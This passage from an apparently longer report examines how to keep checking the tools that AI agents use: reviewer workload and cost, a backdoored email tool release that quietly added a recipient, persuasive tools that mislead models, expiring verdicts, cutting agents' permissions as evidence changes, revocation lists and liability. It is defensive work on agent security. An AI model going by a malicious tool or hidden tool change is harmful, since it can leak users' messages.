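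The screen checks only which tools reach the model, so it could miss an important case. A persuasive new tool can mislead the model while displacing just one irrelevant tool from the list. Even when a suitable tool was guaranteed to be among the ten, the upper limit was only 43%. A better screen would also have the model make a few tool choices.

The figures are also upper limits, so they can show that an agent is unreliable but not that it is reliable. An approval would need a lower limit, which an auditor could calculate from the same trials. The four main models tested were small and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The full test took about three and a half hours on four data-centre processors, which is short enough to repeat every night for a small model. The screen would be more useful for expensive models or pools that change throughout the day.

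### How many changes can people review?

If a company uses 500 tools and each has a new release every week, it faces 26,000 changes a year. If a full review of each change took 20 hours, the company would need 520,000 hours of work a year, or nearly 290 full-time reviewers. If software sent only 5% of the changes to people, and each took two hours to review, one full-time and one part-time reviewer could manage the 2,600 hours of work.

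Automated tests at $10 per change would add $260,000 a year, as much as the reviewers would cost at $100 an hour. Harmful changes that slip through may be a bigger problem than the expense. Suppose ten of the 26,000 changes are harmful, the software flags eight of them, and reviewers recognise six of those eight. Four of the ten would then reach the agents. Only about one in 160 of the changes reviewers see would be harmful, which makes it hard for them to stay alert.

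The assumption of weekly releases may be too pessimistic. At the typical daily rate in Bharti's data, 500 registry entries would change about 2,700 times a year, a tenth of the assumed number. The same 2,600 hours would cover nearly half of those changes. But the registry doesn't record changes to tool definitions and remote code, so the true workload is probably between the two estimates.

Reviewers would do better to choose the 5% by what an update changes, such as a permission or a destination, than by a tool's history or popularity. Kraishan found that servers with unannounced changes had about three times the odds of a serious security warning, but in Bharti's test, re-auditing the 5% of servers that had changed most often caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Roughly half of all later description changes were on servers too new to have any history.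 Kraishan also found almost no correlation between a server's popularity and its number of security warnings.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Kraishan's scanner looked for suspicious patterns in code, and only 56% of the warnings in a hand-checked sample were right. For one kind of flaw, in which a tool can be tricked into running an attacker's commands, only 17% were right. Kraishan recommends blocking releases automatically only for the more reliable kinds of warning, and using further automated analysis to confirm the others before a person sees them. trackr.live adds that tools still under development shouldn't trigger these alerts, because they change constantly and security staff would soon learn to ignore the alerts.

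Some harmful updates will look ordinary to both the software and the reviewer, but a short delay can help avoid them. The malicious Postmark release was public for eight days before Koi reported it, so a company that waited ten days before accepting routine updates would have avoided it. A delay works only if somebody else examines releases in the meantime, and it is the wrong rule for urgent security fixes.

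### Results that lapse when something changes

After the tests and any review, the system would issue a result that lists the approved hashes, the conditions and the date of each check. Brundage and colleagues propose a version of this for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In their version, which they call live certification, a certificate is downgraded after a material change.

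Auditors would check each part of a company as often as its rate of change requires, from reviewing its management and safety culture once or twice a year to continuously monitoring settings and the running system. Companies would also tell auditors about planned changes in advance. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. They also warn auditors against overreacting to small changes, which would be easy without an agreed definition of a "material" change.

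In July 2026, 747 of the 18,543 current verdicts from Bharti's scanner, or 4%, were about descriptions that were no longer published. Only 13 of those verdicts had passed their expiry date, so expiry dates alone would have caught less than 2% of the outdated verdicts, though a much shorter validity period would have caught more. About half of the 747 were already out of date when the scanner issued them, because it had been reading an old copy of the registry.

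The scanner now marks a verdict as stale if the current description doesn't match the one it evaluated. It also doesn't issue verdicts from a copy of the registry more than 24 hours old. Any system of continuous checks needs this second rule, since otherwise it can keep issuing new approvals for old software. Bharti's counts come from a single scanner whose records aren't public, so other researchers can't check them.

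### Restricting an agent instead of stopping it

Blocking every tool whose approval has lapsed would interrupt honest work and give users a reason to turn the checks off. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, instead proposes reducing or restoring an agent's permissions as the evidence about it changes. The owner sets a ceiling that the agent can never exceed.

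The proposal separates two questions about a piece of evidence:

evidence counts = it is valid now AND it applies to the present conditions

Suppose a trading agent was approved after tests in calm markets. If prices start to swing violently, the results are still valid for calm markets, but they don't apply to the new conditions. The system could then lower the agent's trading limit, require human approval for each trade, or let it only make recommendations. The agent could regain its permissions by passing new tests in volatile markets.

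Shajari also deals with actions that have been approved but not yet carried out. Each set of permissions has a number. If an agent gets approval for a trade under number 41 and the permissions are reduced before the trade goes through, the current number becomes 42. The software that controls access to the broker then rejects the trade because it has the old number. The agent has to request approval again under the new limits.

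Shajari tested a prototype on prepared scenarios with a simulated broker. It reduced and restored permissions as intended and rejected outdated trades. The tests show that the program follows its rules in those scenarios, but not that it would prevent harm in a real market or work for other kinds of agent. The prototype also depends on learning of changes in time, and it might never learn of a secret change to a remote tool.

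Restrictions could also ease the patching dilemma. If the email tool's maker discovers a dangerous flaw, it could release a repair as version 1.2.1 with no new permissions or destinations. The company's software could run the repair at once within the old limits, and a reviewer could examine it the next day. If the maker put the repair into version 1.3, customers would have to grant access to the inbox to get it. A rule that urgent repairs must not add permissions or destinations would avoid this.

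The rule wouldn't stop every attack disguised as a repair. The Postmark backdoor needed no new permission or destination, because it added a recipient to messages the tool was already allowed to send. So even urgent repairs to an email tool should first pass the test that checks who actually received a message.

### Withdrawing an approval and reaching its users

If a reviewer later finds that version 1.2 is harmful, they can withdraw its approval by adding it to a signed public list that clients download. The list should name the affected hashes so that customers can also search for other tools that contain the same faulty component. If each approval also lasts only a week, a client that never receives the updated list will still stop accepting the tool within seven days.

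Public logs could also expose a server that gives some users different tool definitions. Under the July 2026 rules in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server's list of tools no longer varies from one connection to another. Clients could therefore publish hashes of the definitions they receive and compare them. If one client's hash differed from everyone else's at the same moment, the server would probably be breaking the rule. A log can't show that the definition everyone received is safe.

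Whoever controls the list of approved tools could also misuse it to shut out competitors, or make a mistake that stops thousands of agents at once. Stanley's *MCP security isn't inevitable* describes Microsoft's plans for a Windows registry of MCP servers that would require signed code, declared privileges and security testing, and would restrict silent changes to tool definitions. Microsoft has enough influence that it could enforce rules a voluntary scheme can't, but it also sells agents that would compete with some of the products under review.

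Clients could instead accept results from several reviewers and let each customer choose which to trust. Developers could then look for the most lenient reviewer, as they can with SOC 2 auditors. Brundage and colleagues favour many auditors overseen by a public body that could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US board oversees the auditors of listed companies. This seems better than a single gatekeeper if the public body has the staff to re-examine some approvals itself.

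### Who pays, and who is liable?

If the $260,000 annual cost of human review were split equally among the 500 tools in the budget, developers would pay $520 a year per tool. A large company could easily afford this, but many tool developers are hobbyists. Kraishan found that the median MCP server had a single star on GitHub, where users give stars to projects they like. Many of these developers would probably abandon their tools rather than pay. Unpaid developers also have no revenue to fund quick responses to a reviewer's questions.

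Customers could share the cost instead. If 1,000 companies used the same 500 tools and relied on one set of reviews, each would pay $260 for the human part. The makers of agent software could also pay, since safe tools make their products more useful. Either way, developers would no longer pay the reviewers who judge their work. A shared review would cover only the tool, so each company would still have to check its own permissions and settings.

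Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of an audit's result, but recognise that an auditor may still hope for more work from a satisfied client. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on payment methods that avoid this dependence. They also recommend limits on how much of an auditor's income comes from one client, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor.

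Liability is less settled. If version 1.2 of the email tool leaks a customer's messages, the customer might blame the developer who wrote it, the reviewer who approved it, the company that gave it access or the maker of the client that ran it. A sensible division would hold each responsible for what it controlled. The reviewer would be responsible for the tests it said it ran, but not for a change the provider hid. The client's maker would be responsible if its software ignored the withdrawal of an approval.

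Some liability would give reviewers more reason to be careful, but unlimited liability would probably lead them to approve very little or charge more than small developers could afford. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed so that victims still have someone to claim against. They also want governments to settle whether ordinary insurance policies cover harm from AI. An insurer that expected to pay for leaked messages would have reason to ask when someone last checked the email tool.

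### What exists so far

| Part of the system | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Signed build records and reproducible builds | Used for ordinary software; signing and build records are rare among MCP servers |
| Remote attestation | Available from cloud companies, but not a standard part of MCP |
| Hash checks on tool definitions | Available in small programs such as mcp-warden |
| Signed tool definitions (ETDI) | Demonstration code |
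| Verdicts that lapse when the text changes | In use in Bharti's scanner since July 2026 |
| Repeated probes of a tool's behaviour | Research experiments |
| Two-stage audit | Researchers have run the full test; the cheap screen is a proposal |
| Permissions tied to current evidence | Prototype with a simulated broker |
| Live certification of AI companies | Proposal |

Nobody appears to have combined these parts into one working system. A company could start with the easier ones by pinning its local tools, saving the approved definitions and limiting which servers each tool may contact. The rest depends partly on common rules. The Model Context Protocol security group's agenda still includes how a client should confirm a server's identity, and whether a change after approval should count as a new version, a reason to ask for approval again or a security incident.
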